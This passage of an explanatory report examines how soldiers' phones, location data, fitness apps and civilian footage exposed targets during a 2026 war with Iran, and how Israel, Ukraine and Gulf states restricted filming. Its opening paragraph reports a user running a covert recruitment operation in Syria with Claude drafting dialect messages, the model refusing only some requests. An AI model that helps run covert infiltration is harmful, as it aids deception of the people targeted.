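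Morpheus cannot access private accounts, but Hamas got into those by pretending to be someone else. This used to require people who knew the language and slang. Anthropic reports that a China-based user who did not speak Arabic ran a covert recruitment effort in Syria, using Claude to draft messages in dialect and translate the replies. Claude refused some of the worst requests, but the operation still went ahead. So AI can take over part of the infiltration too, though a person still chose the targets and ran the conversations.

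Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, an article for Axios, concludes that a handful of people can now mount operations that once took "legions". The dossier cases support this for collecting information. The naval case does not, because nobody has said how many people were involved or whether the handbooks were any good. Three months earlier, Sherman (2026) argued in *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too* that sophisticated states gain the most from open data because they have the money to buy it, the computers to process it and the analysts to make sense of it. Cheap models weaken his point about analysts, but they do not give anyone a satellite, a drone to check that a barracks is still occupied, or fighters who have rehearsed.

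Compiling a file on a single base did not require 2,500 people. If Hamas had 500 usable photos of Nahal Oz, one analyst spending ten minutes on each could have worked out where they were all taken in about two working weeks. It would have taken more work to find those photos among everything that 100,000 soldiers posted, and to do the same for other bases year after year. An AI model could now do much of that sorting, so a group that once had only enough analysts to study one base might be able to monitor all of them.

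## Iranian strikes on American bases in 2026 and limits on soldiers' phones

Before the war, Chinese firms had posted pictures of American bases taken from above. On 17 July 2026 Iranian missiles and drones hit Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan. An American service member stationed there used Meta smart glasses, which have a built-in camera, to film troops running for shelter, and posted the ground-level video on Instagram. On 28 July Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, cited the video in a letter warning his troops that footage like this helps Iran.

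### The attack and the video

The next day, US Central Command (CENTCOM, 2026), which Cooper leads, announced that the attack had killed two service members, left one missing and sent four to Jordanian hospitals. CENTCOM said in an update that searchers found remains at the site on 19 July. AP's *US military says 2 troops are dead and 1 is missing* (2026) describes the deaths as the first from direct Iranian fire since the opening days of the war.

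The Jerusalem Post (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports four deaths at the base, while most accounts report three. It may have included a service member who died in northern Iraq on 18 July, when a team blew up unexploded munitions from an Iranian drone. An Iranian officer counting casualties from press reports could easily have made the same mistake.

Iran could find the base without the video. In February, five months before the attack, The Jerusalem Post reported a New York Times count, based on satellite images, of more than 60 jets parked there. Iran hit missile-defence equipment at the base during the spring fighting. It also struck the base a few days before the deadly attack and slightly injured some Americans, according to officials cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 18, 2026* (2026).

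The video could have shown Iran smaller details, such as which way people ran and which bunker they used. Because the troops were already under fire when it was filmed, it could only have helped with later strikes. Nobody has linked it to a later strike, so it is at level 1 on the four-level scale.

A later strike came on 28 July, the day of Cooper's letter, when Iran fired ballistic missiles at Muwaffaq Salti and ended a four-day pause in the fighting, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Jordan's army said it intercepted five of the missiles, and no American was hurt. But Iran had attacked the base, or claimed to, at least four times in about two weeks, so almost any post from there that month would have come a few days before a strike.

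### What Cooper claimed

The Reuters report *US military may require some troops in Mideast to surrender cell phones* (Stewart, 2026) quotes Cooper's letter. Cooper wrote that Iran could see in near real time whether its strikes had worked by searching news reports and journalists' posts that drew on "reactions, photos, and footage from the cellphones of our troops". He also wrote that detailed disclosures could prompt "a secondary, much more devastating wave of attacks".

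Although the letter went to troops, Cooper directed much of it at the press. He complained that news outlets publishing lists of what had been hit were "essentially performing Iran's Battle Damage Assessment (BDA) for them, free of charge". The smart-glasses video fits this complaint badly because it showed a route to a bunker rather than damage. That route would help an attacker plan the next strike for as long as the bunker was in use, whereas a list of wrecked hangars only helps to assess damage already done and loses value once the attacker has its own images.

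Cooper wrote that the cost "could be measured" in lives, but he did not say that footage had led to any particular strike or death. His spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, called the letter a general reminder about operational security. Cooper's claim that Iran searched such material is an accusation by the side that was hit, like the Russian ministry's about phones at Makiivka. He probably has access to intelligence on what Iranian officers read, so the claim may be more than a guess, but he gave none of that intelligence.

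### Why an attacker facing jamming would want footage

According to Cooper, Iran would normally struggle to judge the results of its strikes because of American electronic jamming and other tactics. Jamming drowns out the radio signals that the enemy's equipment depends on. It can cut a drone's video link and disturb satellite navigation so that a weapon drifts off course. Air defences add to the uncertainty, since the people who launched a missile may not know whether an interceptor destroyed it.

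Iranian missiles can also miss without any jamming. A missile's accuracy is measured by its circular error probable, the radius of the circle around the aim point in which half the missiles would land. According to the Institute for the Study of War, published figures for Iran's medium-range ballistic missiles range from 20 to 500 metres. The 50-metre miss that the officer in Cooper's example cannot confirm would therefore be quite ordinary.

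A bystander's photo can be useful to a country with a limited stock of missiles because it can show whether a strike hit. Suppose, for illustration, that each missile has a one-in-ten chance of hitting a particular building. An attacker who cannot see the results must fire 22 missiles to be 90 per cent sure of at least one hit. An attacker who sees the result of each shot can stop at the first hit, which takes ten missiles on average.

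The same reasoning complicates the warning about a second wave. An attacker normally has reason to stop firing at a building reported to be in ruins and to fire again after a reported miss. But if the aim is to kill people, reports of a successful strike could still encourage a second one, because they might show that a base is occupied. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 24, 2026* (2026) argues that Iran did have this aim, and was attacking sleeping quarters and recreation buildings to inflict a steady number of American casualties so that public pressure would force Washington to stop its air campaign.

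Commanders had also moved most personnel away from some bases at the start of the war. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, suggested that they may have made the emptied areas look occupied. If so, a video of troops running out of a particular building could undermine the deception, unlike a picture of a bare runway.

### What Iran could see from above

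Iran had pictures of the damage without help from American soldiers. The Washington Post's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026) examined 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media. It confirmed 109 by comparing them with European satellite images and, where possible, images from the American company Planet. The other 19 were inconclusive. In all, it counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites up to 14 April.

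Iranian media had already published images of 207 of the 217 structures on the newspaper's list, or about 95 per cent. This weakens Cooper's complaint about the press, at least for reports that come out weeks later, because an American newspaper's confirmation adds little for an officer who has the original picture.

The July attack followed the same pattern. The US government had asked for other imagery to be blurred, so The New York Times used Iranian satellite images to find at least 20 damaged structures at Muwaffaq Salti. It corroborated the Iranian images with video taken on the ground and lower-resolution images from NASA and the European Space Agency.

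Some of the Iranian pictures may have come from a reconnaissance satellite that Iran bought from China in 2024. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Financial Times report that Iran used the satellite to target American bases in the spring. The institute also cites reports that Russia had given Iran the locations of American ships and aircraft, and that US officials suspected Russia and China of helping with the July strikes. These reports rest largely on anonymous officials. If they are right, Iran had several ways to observe a base without relying on social media posts.

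Footage from the ground can be online within minutes, while a satellite passes over a given place for only a few minutes and may take a day or more to return. The New York Times could date the destruction of a hangar at Muwaffaq Salti only to some point between Wednesday and Friday. Cooper's claim is therefore plausible for the few hours in which a staff decides whether to fire again at the same target, but after that satellites can supply the information. Reuters says only that the smart-glasses video appeared during July, so it isn't clear whether it was online early enough to inform such a decision.

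The satellite pictures that Iran published are also weak evidence of how often it missed, because a state news agency has little reason to publish pictures of misses. Cancian reviewed the pictures for The Washington Post, saw no stray craters, and concluded that the attacks were precise. But the Institute for the Study of War's account of Iran's poor accuracy against Israel suggests that Iran may have missed often. If so, its officers would have had more use for footage than the published pictures imply.

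### Phones as a source of location data

Soldiers' phones also gave away positions even when nobody was filming. Each smartphone has an advertising ID, a number that lets companies recognise the same device in different apps, and data brokers sell records of where such devices have been. On 14 April, in reply to questions from Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, about the data that phones send to advertisers, CENTCOM (2026) said it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries exploiting commercial location data "to target or surveil US personnel in theater".

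According to Stars and Stripes (2026), lawmakers called this the first time the Defense Department had confirmed that adversaries were using such data against American troops in an active war zone. The admission is unusually direct, but the phrase "target or surveil" is broad. CENTCOM did not name the adversaries or say that a strike had followed.

Financial Times' *US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech* (2026) reports a US official's claim that actors linked to Iran had abused advertising databases to track phones in Iraqi Kurdistan. It also reports that phone companies in the region blocked a wave of requests for the location of particular phones roaming on their networks, both before the war and in its first days. Some of the requests could be traced to an Iranian operator. Unlike tracking through advertising data, these requests exploit the system that phone networks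 use to find roaming customers, and they return only a rough location. Because the networks blocked them, the requests are good evidence that someone was trying to locate the phones but weak evidence that they succeeded.

Another US official told the newspaper that any claim that data tracking played a significant role in the attacks was "a departure from the facts". That is consistent with CENTCOM's answer to Wyden if Iran tried to use the data but gained little. It is also consistent with Cooper's letter, since location data mainly helps to find people, while footage mainly helps to judge a strike.

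Location data probably matters most away from the large bases. The American military moved people into hotels in several countries to protect them, and Iran and its allied militias hit hotels in Iraq, Bahrain and elsewhere. Maps show where hotels are, but not which ones house Americans. Iran had other ways to find out, though. The Crowne Plaza in Manama, which a missile hit, held several Defense Department contracts listed in a public government spending database. Some personnel had written hotel reviews and Facebook posts. Experts told the Financial Times that human spotters were another likely source, and that only further investigation could connect a particular attack with phone tracking.

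*US bases, troops are once again being exposed by Strava* (Slayton, 2026) summarises a Sky News investigation which found that more than 1,300 users of Strava, an app that records workouts and their routes, had logged exercise at military sites in the Middle East. Iran later attacked many of those sites, but that alone is little evidence that it used Strava data to choose targets, because people exercise at every large base and Iran attacked most of them.

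Troops at Muwaffaq Salti regularly posted their runs on a running app, stopped in March and started again in April, by then mostly around the barracks. In July Iran attacked the base's housing. It had already hit living quarters at several other bases by the middle of April, so it did not need the runs to think of targeting housing. But the runs could have shown which barracks were occupied again, which a satellite picture of a roof does not show.

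Sky News also followed a Navy contractor in Bahrain who left the Fifth Fleet's headquarters after Iran struck it in the opening hours of the war. Within days, Iran targeted the contractor's hotel. One person's log is weak evidence that the contractor's stay and the attack were connected, because Iran attacked many hotels.

The military had plenty of warning. In 2018, Strava's public map of user activity revealed an American base in Niger and the outlines of others, and the Defense Department then banned its personnel from using geolocation features. In March 2026, a French sailor's runs on the deck of the aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle gave away the ship's position at sea.

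### Fabricated damage

Online searches for the results of a strike will also turn up fakes. In March 2026 AFP reported that Tehran Times, an English-language daily aligned with the Iranian state, had posted before-and-after pictures of a "completely destroyed" American radar in Qatar. Millions of people saw the fake, which researchers found was an AI-altered Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain from the year before. A row of cars stood in exactly the same places in the original and the altered version.

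Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst, found another fake satellite image that appeared to show American and Israeli aircraft bombing the painted outline of a plane while Iran kept its real planes elsewhere. The coordinates printed on the image were gibberish, and AFP detected SynthID in it, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their images. Accounts posing as open-source analysts have also spread such material.

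Iranian officers could check a picture of a base against their own satellite images, so these fakes were more likely to fool the public than the general staff. A militia without satellites would have more trouble spotting them, and so would anyone who used an AI model to search posts for signs of damage. Models report damage more often when told that a place is known for it, as Chen and colleagues found with disaster images.

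Fakes also reduce the one advantage of footage from the ground, which is that it can arrive before the next satellite pass. If a military staff must check a video before acting on it, the check uses up some of that lead time. But a video from a real service member's account with years of ordinary posts is much easier to trust than an anonymous clip, so armies have reason to worry more about their own soldiers' accounts than about war videos in general.

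The Washington Post found no manipulation in any of the Iranian satellite images it examined. However, the Institute for the Study of War said the Revolutionary Guards made a false claim about the results of their July missile attacks. Genuine footage from American soldiers can disprove such claims, so suppressing it also makes it harder for the American side to refute them.

### The political interest in less footage

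Eighteen American troops had died in the war by late July, and more than 600 had been wounded. Stewart reports that only about one in three Americans supported the war. Democratic lawmakers were asking for details of the damage to radar towers, barracks and hangars. They also wanted the military to release its investigation into a probable American strike on a girls' school in Iran on the first day of the war. The Pentagon often declined to comment on Iranian claims of attacks or to describe the incidents that had injured its troops, citing operational security.

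Footage of casualties is awkward for any government fighting an unpopular war. If the Institute for the Study of War is right about the attacks on sleeping quarters, Iran also wanted Americans to see it. An officer could sincerely believe that a video of wounded soldiers helps the enemy, while a politician could want it gone before an election, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart.

How long the secrecy lasts helps show whether it is meant to keep information from Iran. If the worry is that Iran will learn within hours where its missiles landed, a delay is enough, as in Ukraine, where reporters hold back pictures of military sites for 12 hours. That worry does not explain why damage from March was still unacknowledged in May, long after Iranian media had published pictures of it. An official account might still reveal something the pictures don't, such as whether a damaged radar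 still works. That would justify withholding technical details, but the number of buildings hit could still be published.

Straight Arrow News' *Troops are posting videos of Iran strikes* notes that taking phones away could also cut off a source of unfiltered information about the dangers troops face. The Pentagon's silence makes that source more valuable, and families who cannot get an answer from the military can still read Iran's announcements.

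### The limits on American phones

The rules in force during the war dealt mainly with location data. According to CENTCOM's answers to Wyden, a policy letter of 4 December 2025 restricted geolocation features, with stricter limits at each higher level of alert. Under the related guidance, personnel were to switch geolocation off when they did not need it, review their privacy settings and share less in public. The guidance included a warning that switching geolocation off does not always fully disable it on commercial products. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, Cooper ordered the highest alert level for the whole region, which brought in the strictest controls. Personnel could still have and use their own smartphones.

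The runs around the barracks at Muwaffaq Salti began again in April, more than a month after the strictest controls took effect. Either commanders did not enforce the controls or some soldiers did not know that they covered running apps. Limiting geolocation features also does not stop someone from working out where a video was filmed from what it shows.

By the end of July the military was considering confiscating soldiers' phones. Two sources told Reuters that some troops in Jordan had heard their phones would be taken in the coming days. A third said the idea was under discussion for the region but was not certain. Daily Wire's *Iran's Latest Weapon?* (2026) reported on 1 August that a Defense Department official would not say whether anyone had received such an order. In mid-August Slayton still described confiscation as something that might happen. No public report since then has confirmed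 that the military collected the phones.

There was a precedent in January 2020, when the 82nd Airborne Division told about 3,500 paratroopers deploying to the Middle East at short notice to leave their phones and other personal electronics behind. Joe.My.God.'s *Newly Deployed Troops Told To Leave Phones Behind* (2020), a blog post quoting Insider, adds that the division promised to set up call centres at some point so that soldiers could phone home. Telling a unit to leave phones at home is easier than taking them from people who have relied on them for months.

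Confiscating soldiers' phones would stop most running logs, the advertising data from personal phones and the roaming requests, and it would make videos much harder to post. An order would also have to name glasses and watches, since the video Cooper complained about was not filmed with a phone. Confiscation would not affect satellites, Russian intelligence or local residents with their own phones.

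Two sources told Reuters that the possible phone seizures had alarmed some families, who had spent months reading Iranian claims of deadly strikes. Many troops use their phones to tell relatives that they are safe. Without those messages, relatives would not know after an attack whether a soldier had been killed or had just been ordered to give up the phone.

Lawmakers had mostly objected to the sale of location data. On 28 May, two months before Cooper's letter, Senator Wyden, Republican congressman Pat Harrigan and 12 other members of both parties wrote to the Pentagon about it. *Foreign Adversaries Are Using Commercial Location Data to Target US Servicemembers*, from Wyden's office, sets out their demand that the Defense Department prevent the collection and sale of service members' personal information. They blamed the department's leaders for ignoring recommendations from federal cybersecurity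 experts. Harrigan has also proposed a law to stop technology companies from selling data on government employees. These proposals would block the sale of data and let soldiers keep their phones, but they would not stop anybody from posting a video.

The government had not yet secured its own phones. CENTCOM told Wyden that it had switched off personalised advertising on official devices, but that another advertising setting remained on and users could change it. It expected to finish moving the phones by 6 May to a system that could disable location services completely. If the military did order soldiers to surrender their personal phones, it did so after a long period in which it had not finished the simpler job of securing official ones.

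### How Russia and Israel police soldiers' phones

A 2019 Russian law forbids soldiers on duty to carry devices that can record pictures or locations and share them online, and in 2024 parliament made breaches at the front punishable by several days' arrest. The ban was in force during the Makiivka strike, so either the defence ministry was wrong to blame phones or the ban had failed.

Israel has had similar trouble. Ynet's *IDF soldiers took their smartphones into Lebanon* reports that troops of the 36th Division ignored their briefings, took phones across the border, and posted photos and videos from there. The army gave verbal warnings. According to Ynet, Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, has Iranian technology that can pinpoint troops from their phones.

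Israel National News reports that Israeli soldiers in Lebanon got digital SIM cards from Lebanese sources, without permission, because their own reception was poor. They used them for private calls and for WhatsApp groups in which their companies coordinated operations. A ban on phones is hard to enforce when troops have no better way to communicate, and soldiers who hide phones for that purpose can also take photos with them.

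The Israeli army also tries to catch posts after they go up. Israel Hayom's *IDF's digital security nightmare* (May 2025) found that sensitive information was still circulating freely on social media five months after the army had decided to overhaul its rules on exposing soldiers. The army then turned to Morpheus, an AI system that monitors soldiers' public accounts. According to Ynet's *IDF deploys new AI system to track soldiers’ social media leaks*, Morpheus scans text, pictures and videos for material such as footage from inside a base, a classified location or sensitive equipment. It alerts an information security officer, who reviews the case and can tell the soldier to delete the post. The army plans to send automatic warnings to soldiers' phones later, and Israel National News reports that in serious cases an officer will call the soldier.

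The pilot followed about 45,000 soldiers for some months and flagged thousands of cases. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, that is one case for every 23 soldiers. At that rate, the full system, with about 170,000 soldiers, would produce at least 7,500 cases over the same period for officers to read one by one. The reports do not say how many flagged posts were false alarms or how many dangerous posts the system missed.

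Morpheus does not monitor reservists, a large gap in an army that relies on them so heavily in war. It also acts only after a soldier has posted. Deleting a picture an hour later achieves little if an enemy's program saves every new picture as it appears, but it does hide the picture from an enemy that looks through accounts weeks afterwards, as Hamas's staff probably often did. Morpheus may therefore protect the layout of a base fairly well but be too slow to hide the result of a missile strike from an enemy watching for it.

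In November 2025 the army was still seeking internal legal approval for the system, which it admitted was intrusive. Elhusseiny (2025), in *Israel’s ‘Morpheus’ AI System*, an article for the Arab fact-checking site Misbar, asks whether the system will also remove evidence of war crimes. The reported triggers concern bases, locations and equipment, not misconduct, but soldiers sometimes film misconduct in places that the army wants to hide. A video of a beaten prisoner inside a base would set off the same alert as a video of a radar, and an officer of the army it incriminates would decide whether to delete it.

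## Bans on filming strikes in Ukraine, Israel and the Gulf

An army can order its soldiers to hand in their phones, but civilians see most of the missiles that land in a city. Ukraine, Israel and the Gulf states have therefore restricted what residents and journalists may film or publish after a strike, partly because they say the pictures help the enemy aim. The rules vary widely in what they forbid, and courts in Ukraine and the Gulf have sent people to prison for breaking them.

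### Ukraine's Article 114-2

Ukraine's parliament added Article 114-2 to the criminal code on 24 March 2022, a month into the invasion, and it took effect three days later. *Unauthorized dissemination of information* gives the full title of the amending law, which concerns information about weapons bound for Ukraine and the movement or placement of Ukrainian forces. Part 2 of the article, which covers the whereabouts of forces, carries five to eight years in prison. Part 3, which covers people who intend the enemy to have the information, carries at least eight years. The article does not apply to information that the General Staff or the Defence Ministry has already published.

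On that wording, a video of a burning power station is a crime only if it also gives away troops, weapons or air defences. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Order No. 73* (2022), which sets the rules for accredited journalists, does cover strike damage. 1+1 arguably broke those rules when it filmed the Kyiv tank workshop. The version in force since January 2025 bars journalists from disclosing the results of enemy strikes on military sites and critical infrastructure unless officials have published them. It also tells commanders to divide their areas into green, yellow and red zones. Journalists may work in a red zone only to document Russian war crimes, and only with an escort who checks their footage. Those who break the rules can lose their accreditation.

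Ukraine's security service, the SSU, takes a broader view of what is criminal. It warns that Russian forces who have seen the results of an attack "can strike again and with higher precision", and that people who share such footage are criminally liable. Its example is a man who sent friends a video of a drone attack that clearly showed the damage to a critical infrastructure facility. The SSU introduces him as someone to whom "exactly" this happened, but the man says only that his friends put the video online, that propaganda outlets then used it, and that it "could" have helped to adjust later strikes. The SSU does not mention a second, more accurate strike on the facility, and it probably would have if it knew of one.

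The legal scholars Мовчан and Гель (2026), in *Проблеми караності несанкціонованого поширення військово значущої інформації (ст. 114-2 КК)*, read 317 convictions under Article 114-2 from 2022 to 2025. Courts suspended the sentence in 111 cases (35 per cent). In another 27, judges went below the legal minimum or chose a milder punishment, such as a fine, that the article does not provide for. Мовчан and Гель think judges are working around a badly written law whose only penalty is prison. They propose adding fines and corrective labour for civilians, and restrictions on service for soldiers. Some of the convicted soldiers had only shown off a weapon or told relatives where they were.

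They are much less forgiving towards informants. One man sent Russian special services the location of Ukrainian troops. He was pleased when 11 missiles hit garages where troops were based, because he had been trying to get them shelled for half a year. This is the clearest link between information and a strike in the cases the study describes, and a ban on posting videos would not have stopped him. The study does not count how many of the 317 had posted a photo or video.

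In October 2025 Ukraine's Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a woman who filmed the location of a military police unit and posted the video on TikTok and on her YouTube channel, which had 12,700 subscribers. According to the Ukrainian Judiciary's *The Military Law Enforcement Service is a special law enforcement formation* (2025), the judges reasoned that footage of soldiers or equipment at a site confirms that the site is working normally, and that spreading it may create a threat. They also rejected the defence's claim that everyone knew where the unit was. A month earlier, the court had upheld the conviction of a woman who told a relative in Russia where border guards were stationed, according to the Ukrainian Judiciary's *State Border Guard Units of Ukraine classified as military formations* (2025).

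The offence is sharing the footage, not filming for oneself. In October 2026 the Ukrainian news site KP.UA reported on a 43-year-old Kyiv man who had filmed an air-defence vehicle on a bridge through his windscreen. Prosecutors accuse him of sending the video to the Telegram channel of a pro-Russian blogger under Ukrainian sanctions, and he faces up to eight years in prison. An SSU expert assessment found that the harm came from spreading the footage, which showed enough of the surroundings to locate the vehicle.

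### Israel's censor

Israel has a standing military censor whose powers come from emergency regulations of 1945, and publishing in defiance of it is a criminal offence. During the twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025, the censor told journalists not to show exact impact points near security sites. It issued new guidelines in March 2026, after the second war began. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran is the first war of the social media age* reports that they forbid all reporting on missile impacts "in or around security sites" but let journalists film at civilian impact sites. They also broadly restrict broadcasting interceptions, and the army limits the information it releases on how many missiles and drones Iran has fired.

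The civilian exception preserves a good deal of reporting, but it also lets through some of what the censor wants to hide, because Iran knows where it aimed. A picture of a wrecked apartment block a few streets from a headquarters may show that the missile missed, and by roughly how much. The words "or around" are presumably there to cover such pictures, but bases stand in the middle of towns, so the more broadly the censor reads those words, the less remains of the exception.

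### The Gulf states

When Iran began firing at Gulf states on 28 February 2026, their governments issued blanket warnings within days. Qatar told the public not to circulate unverified clips or sensitive content. Kuwait asked people not to film interceptions, and two weeks later introduced prison terms of up to ten years for spreading information about military bodies if it could undermine public confidence. Bahrain banned filming or sharing any military operation, movement or site on 4 March. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the attorney general declared it illegal to publish images of strikes, and the authorities encouraged residents to report anyone who did.

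Amnesty International's *Gulf states arrest over 1,000 and strip citizenship for online war posts* gives the fullest count of arrests. The penalties in the table come from police warnings, court sentences and *Criminalizing Truth*, a joint statement signed by the press-freedom group Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) and other organisations.

| Country | Arrests | Accusations | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
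| UAE | at least 375 (3 March to 8 April) | publishing real or fabricated footage, spreading rumours, glorifying Iran | at least two years and 200,000 dirhams (about $55,000) for contradicting official announcements |
| Qatar | 313 (28 February to 9 March) | filming and sharing videos, spreading misleading information | up to five years for resharing rumours, which courts can double in wartime |
| Bahrain | 47 announced (1 to 14 March); more than 303 by local groups' count to 5 May | posting about the attacks, sympathy with Iran, photographing restricted places | sentences of one to ten years |
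| Kuwait | 33 (1 to 30 March) | sympathy with "terrorist groups", harmful videos, mocking security agencies, unauthorised drone filming | up to ten years |
| Saudi Arabia | at least 3, none announced | sharing videos of strikes or "misleading" posts, sympathy with other parties to the war | up to five years and 3 million riyals |

The figures governments announced and the three Saudi cases add up to 771. The total passes 1,000 only with the local groups' figure for Bahrain, which includes people arrested after protests in mourning for Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The real number may well be higher, since The Philadelphia Inquirer reports more than 500 arrests in Qatar, citing the country's interior ministry. But many of those arrested had posted opinions, rumours or AI-generated fakes. Nobody has published how many were held for genuine footage of a strike, the only group the military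 argument applies to.

Some of the individual cases are hard to connect with targeting, because the people charged had reposted material that an Iranian officer could have found without them. Ahmed Shihab-Eldin, a Kuwaiti-American journalist, spent 52 days in custody in Kuwait after reposting war images that international media had already published, including a video, verified by CNN, of an American fighter jet crashing near a US air base. A court acquitted him on one charge and suspended punishment on two others, and Kuwait then revoked his citizenship. *Filming Conflict and the Boundaries of Expression*, by the human-rights group ADHRB, notes that the UAE has also charged people for reposting material already in circulation.

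A Bahraini whom Amnesty International calls Ali reposted a video of an attack on a US base on the first day of the war. He took it down about three hours later and shared the interior ministry's warning instead. Police checked his phone, told him there had been a misunderstanding and let him sign a pledge of loyalty. Nearly six weeks later the authorities took away his nationality and then deported him.

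### What footage can tell an attacker

The military argument for these bans is stronger than these cases suggest. Seeing where a missile landed lets the attacker correct a consistent error, such as a guidance fault that always carries missiles off in the same direction. It doesn't help with misses caused by scatter, which differs from shot to shot.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a type of missile lands on average 300 metres east of its aim point, and that shots scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 100 metres in each direction. Only about one shot in 600 will land within 50 metres of the target. An attacker who learns from four short videos where four shots fell can estimate the average error and adjust the aim to cancel it. About one shot in ten will then land within 50 metres, some 60 times as many as before.

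Footage of a successful defence can also help the attacker, because it may show where an interceptor came from and lets the attacker count how many the defender has used. In March the UAE stopped reporting separately how many incoming weapons it had detected and how many it had intercepted. Brian Carter of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026), thinks the reason was operational security, because each interception leaves Iran with one fewer interceptor to worry about.

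*Press crackdowns in Gulf spike following Iran war, risk becoming permanent*, published by the press freedom group Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), finds "a tangible military logic" in filming bans, because viral videos show an enemy the damage from its strikes in real time and help it adjust its targeting. It adds that Israel and Ukraine restrict reporting for similar reasons. Admiral Cooper made the same case to American troops that July.

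CPJ objects that the Gulf rules go far beyond this purpose. They use vague terms such as "public morale", and the authorities have punished people for sharing verified information about events in public view. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a limit on expression must be set out clearly in law, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. Amnesty International applies the same test and reaches the same conclusion as CPJ.

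Dubai's police threatened prison for content that contradicts official announcements. If the purpose is to stop Iran correcting its aim, the rule should cover any video that shows an impact point or a launcher, whatever the government has said about the attack. A real video of a near miss would help Iran just as much if it agreed with the official account.

### What the UAE announced and what the footage shows

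Bellingcat's *The War You're Not Allowed to See* (2026) compared official announcements in the UAE with videos and satellite images and found that the announcements were often wrong. On 3 March someone on a vessel filmed a drone descending on the oil port of Fujairah. The emirate's media office announced that debris from a successful interception had started a fire, but Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, saw no sign of an interception. Satellite images from 7 March show at least three storage tanks destroyed. The advice group Detained in Dubai told Bellingcat that the authorities had detained a Vietnamese man who filmed the strike and posted the video.

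Other official accounts also differed from the evidence. Officials blamed a fire at Jebel Ali port on 1 March on debris landing on one berth, but a satellite image from the same day shows two fires about 3 kilometres apart, one of them in the port's military area. Dubai's media office described a "limited" fire at the Burj Al Arab hotel, but footage shows flames reaching about 30 metres up the building. When a drone flew into a 19th-floor apartment in another Dubai block, that day's official statements mentioned only successful air defence. Bellingcat asked the UAE authorities how they distinguish strikes from debris and got no reply.

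A government at war may have a good reason to make false statements of this kind. If Iran believes that the UAE shot down a drone that got through, it may abandon a method that works. But the deception only works on someone who lacks a better source. Fires at Fujairah appeared in NASA's free fire-detection data from the day of the attack, and commercial satellites photographed the smoke the next day. Iran could buy or take such pictures, and its state media published many during the war. People living beside the port were less likely to have satellite imagery, so the false account was more likely to mislead them.

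The apartment strike is a better case for the ban. The videos show a direct hit with limited damage and no explosion, so the drone's warhead had apparently failed. An Iranian engineer would have wanted to know that, and a satellite image of the roof could hardly have shown it. Footage from the ground also shows the sides of buildings and whether a weapon arrived intact or in pieces. The claim that satellites show everything anyway is too strong, though it holds fairly well for burning fuel tanks and craters.

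### The cost to the record of civilian harm

A court in Bahrain sentenced the photojournalist Sayed Baqer Al-Kamel to ten years in prison after he filmed a residential area following an apparent strike and shared the footage. Local press groups told CPJ that the rules on photography were unclear when police arrested him. The footage might have shown Iran where a weapon fell, but it might also have been evidence against Iran, since an attack on a residential area can be a war crime.

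*Criminalizing Truth* argues that the bans leave victims unable to prove what happened to them, and that pictures taken by civilians are increasingly important in war-crimes cases. The Gulf governments were suppressing evidence of attacks on their own residents by an enemy they were accusing of aggression. They may have kept their own evidence, as Ukraine's police do at strike sites, but outsiders cannot check the official record against other footage if nobody else was allowed to film.

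Pictures soon became scarce. Bellingcat noticed fewer videos from the UAE in the weeks before its report of 2 April. Semafor's *Gulf media crackdown sanitizes images of the war* (2026) found that some global news agencies stopped publishing original pictures of damage in the UAE after state media reported a journalist's arrest on 17 March. In Saudi Arabia, a worker who photographed the damage to a petrochemical complex deleted the pictures almost at once, but officials still searched his and his colleagues' phones as they left their dormitory. A journalist in Riyadh told Amnesty International that it had become much harder to identify witnesses and document incidents.

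Semafor reported that photos of malls and beaches that were emptier than usual also disappeared from the agencies' output. Such photos would not help anyone aim a missile, but they would hurt a country that depends on visitors and foreign residents. CPJ points out that Dubai and Doha promote an image of complete stability, which footage of interceptions threatens. Lana Nusseibeh of the UAE's foreign ministry told the BBC that the law exists so that people can rely on credible information and feel safe, a reason that concerns public calm more than missiles.

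A filming ban can be meant both to protect tourism and to keep targeting information from an attacker. The attorney general's case against 35 people included a charge that their posts had "harmed defence measures". But a ban with only a military purpose would have allowed pictures of empty beaches, and could have ended soon after the attacker knew what it had hit.

### Whether a ban made later strikes less accurate

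No public evidence shows that a ban on filming made later strikes less accurate. Officials in Ukraine and the Gulf say that footage helps the enemy, but none has given a dated example in which video of a missed strike helped the next one land closer. A successful ban would be hard to detect because the result would be that missiles continued to miss.

The UAE came close to providing a natural experiment, because original agency pictures of damage stopped appearing after 17 March while Iran was still attacking. Comparing how often Iran's weapons hit before and after that date would require the number that got through, and the UAE had stopped publishing the figures needed to work that out. Even with those figures, a fall in accuracy might have had nothing to do with videos, because the defenders' stock of interceptors, Iran's stock of missiles and its choice of targets all changed during those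 weeks.

A ban also may not hide a strike on a city, because the attacker needs only one good video. Suppose 200 people see an impact and each decides independently whether to post a video. If each has a 20 per cent chance of posting, at least one video is practically certain to appear. If fear of arrest cuts each person's chance to 1 per cent, there is still an 87 per cent chance that somebody posts. At a remote site with ten witnesses, the same fear cuts the chance of a video appearing from 89 to 10 per cent. So arrests might keep a strike on an isolated radar station secret, but they will rarely do so for a hotel or an airport, even though the penalties fall mostly on people in cities.

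An AI model could find the one useful clip among thousands of posts sooner, which makes a partial ban weaker still.

### Delays before publication

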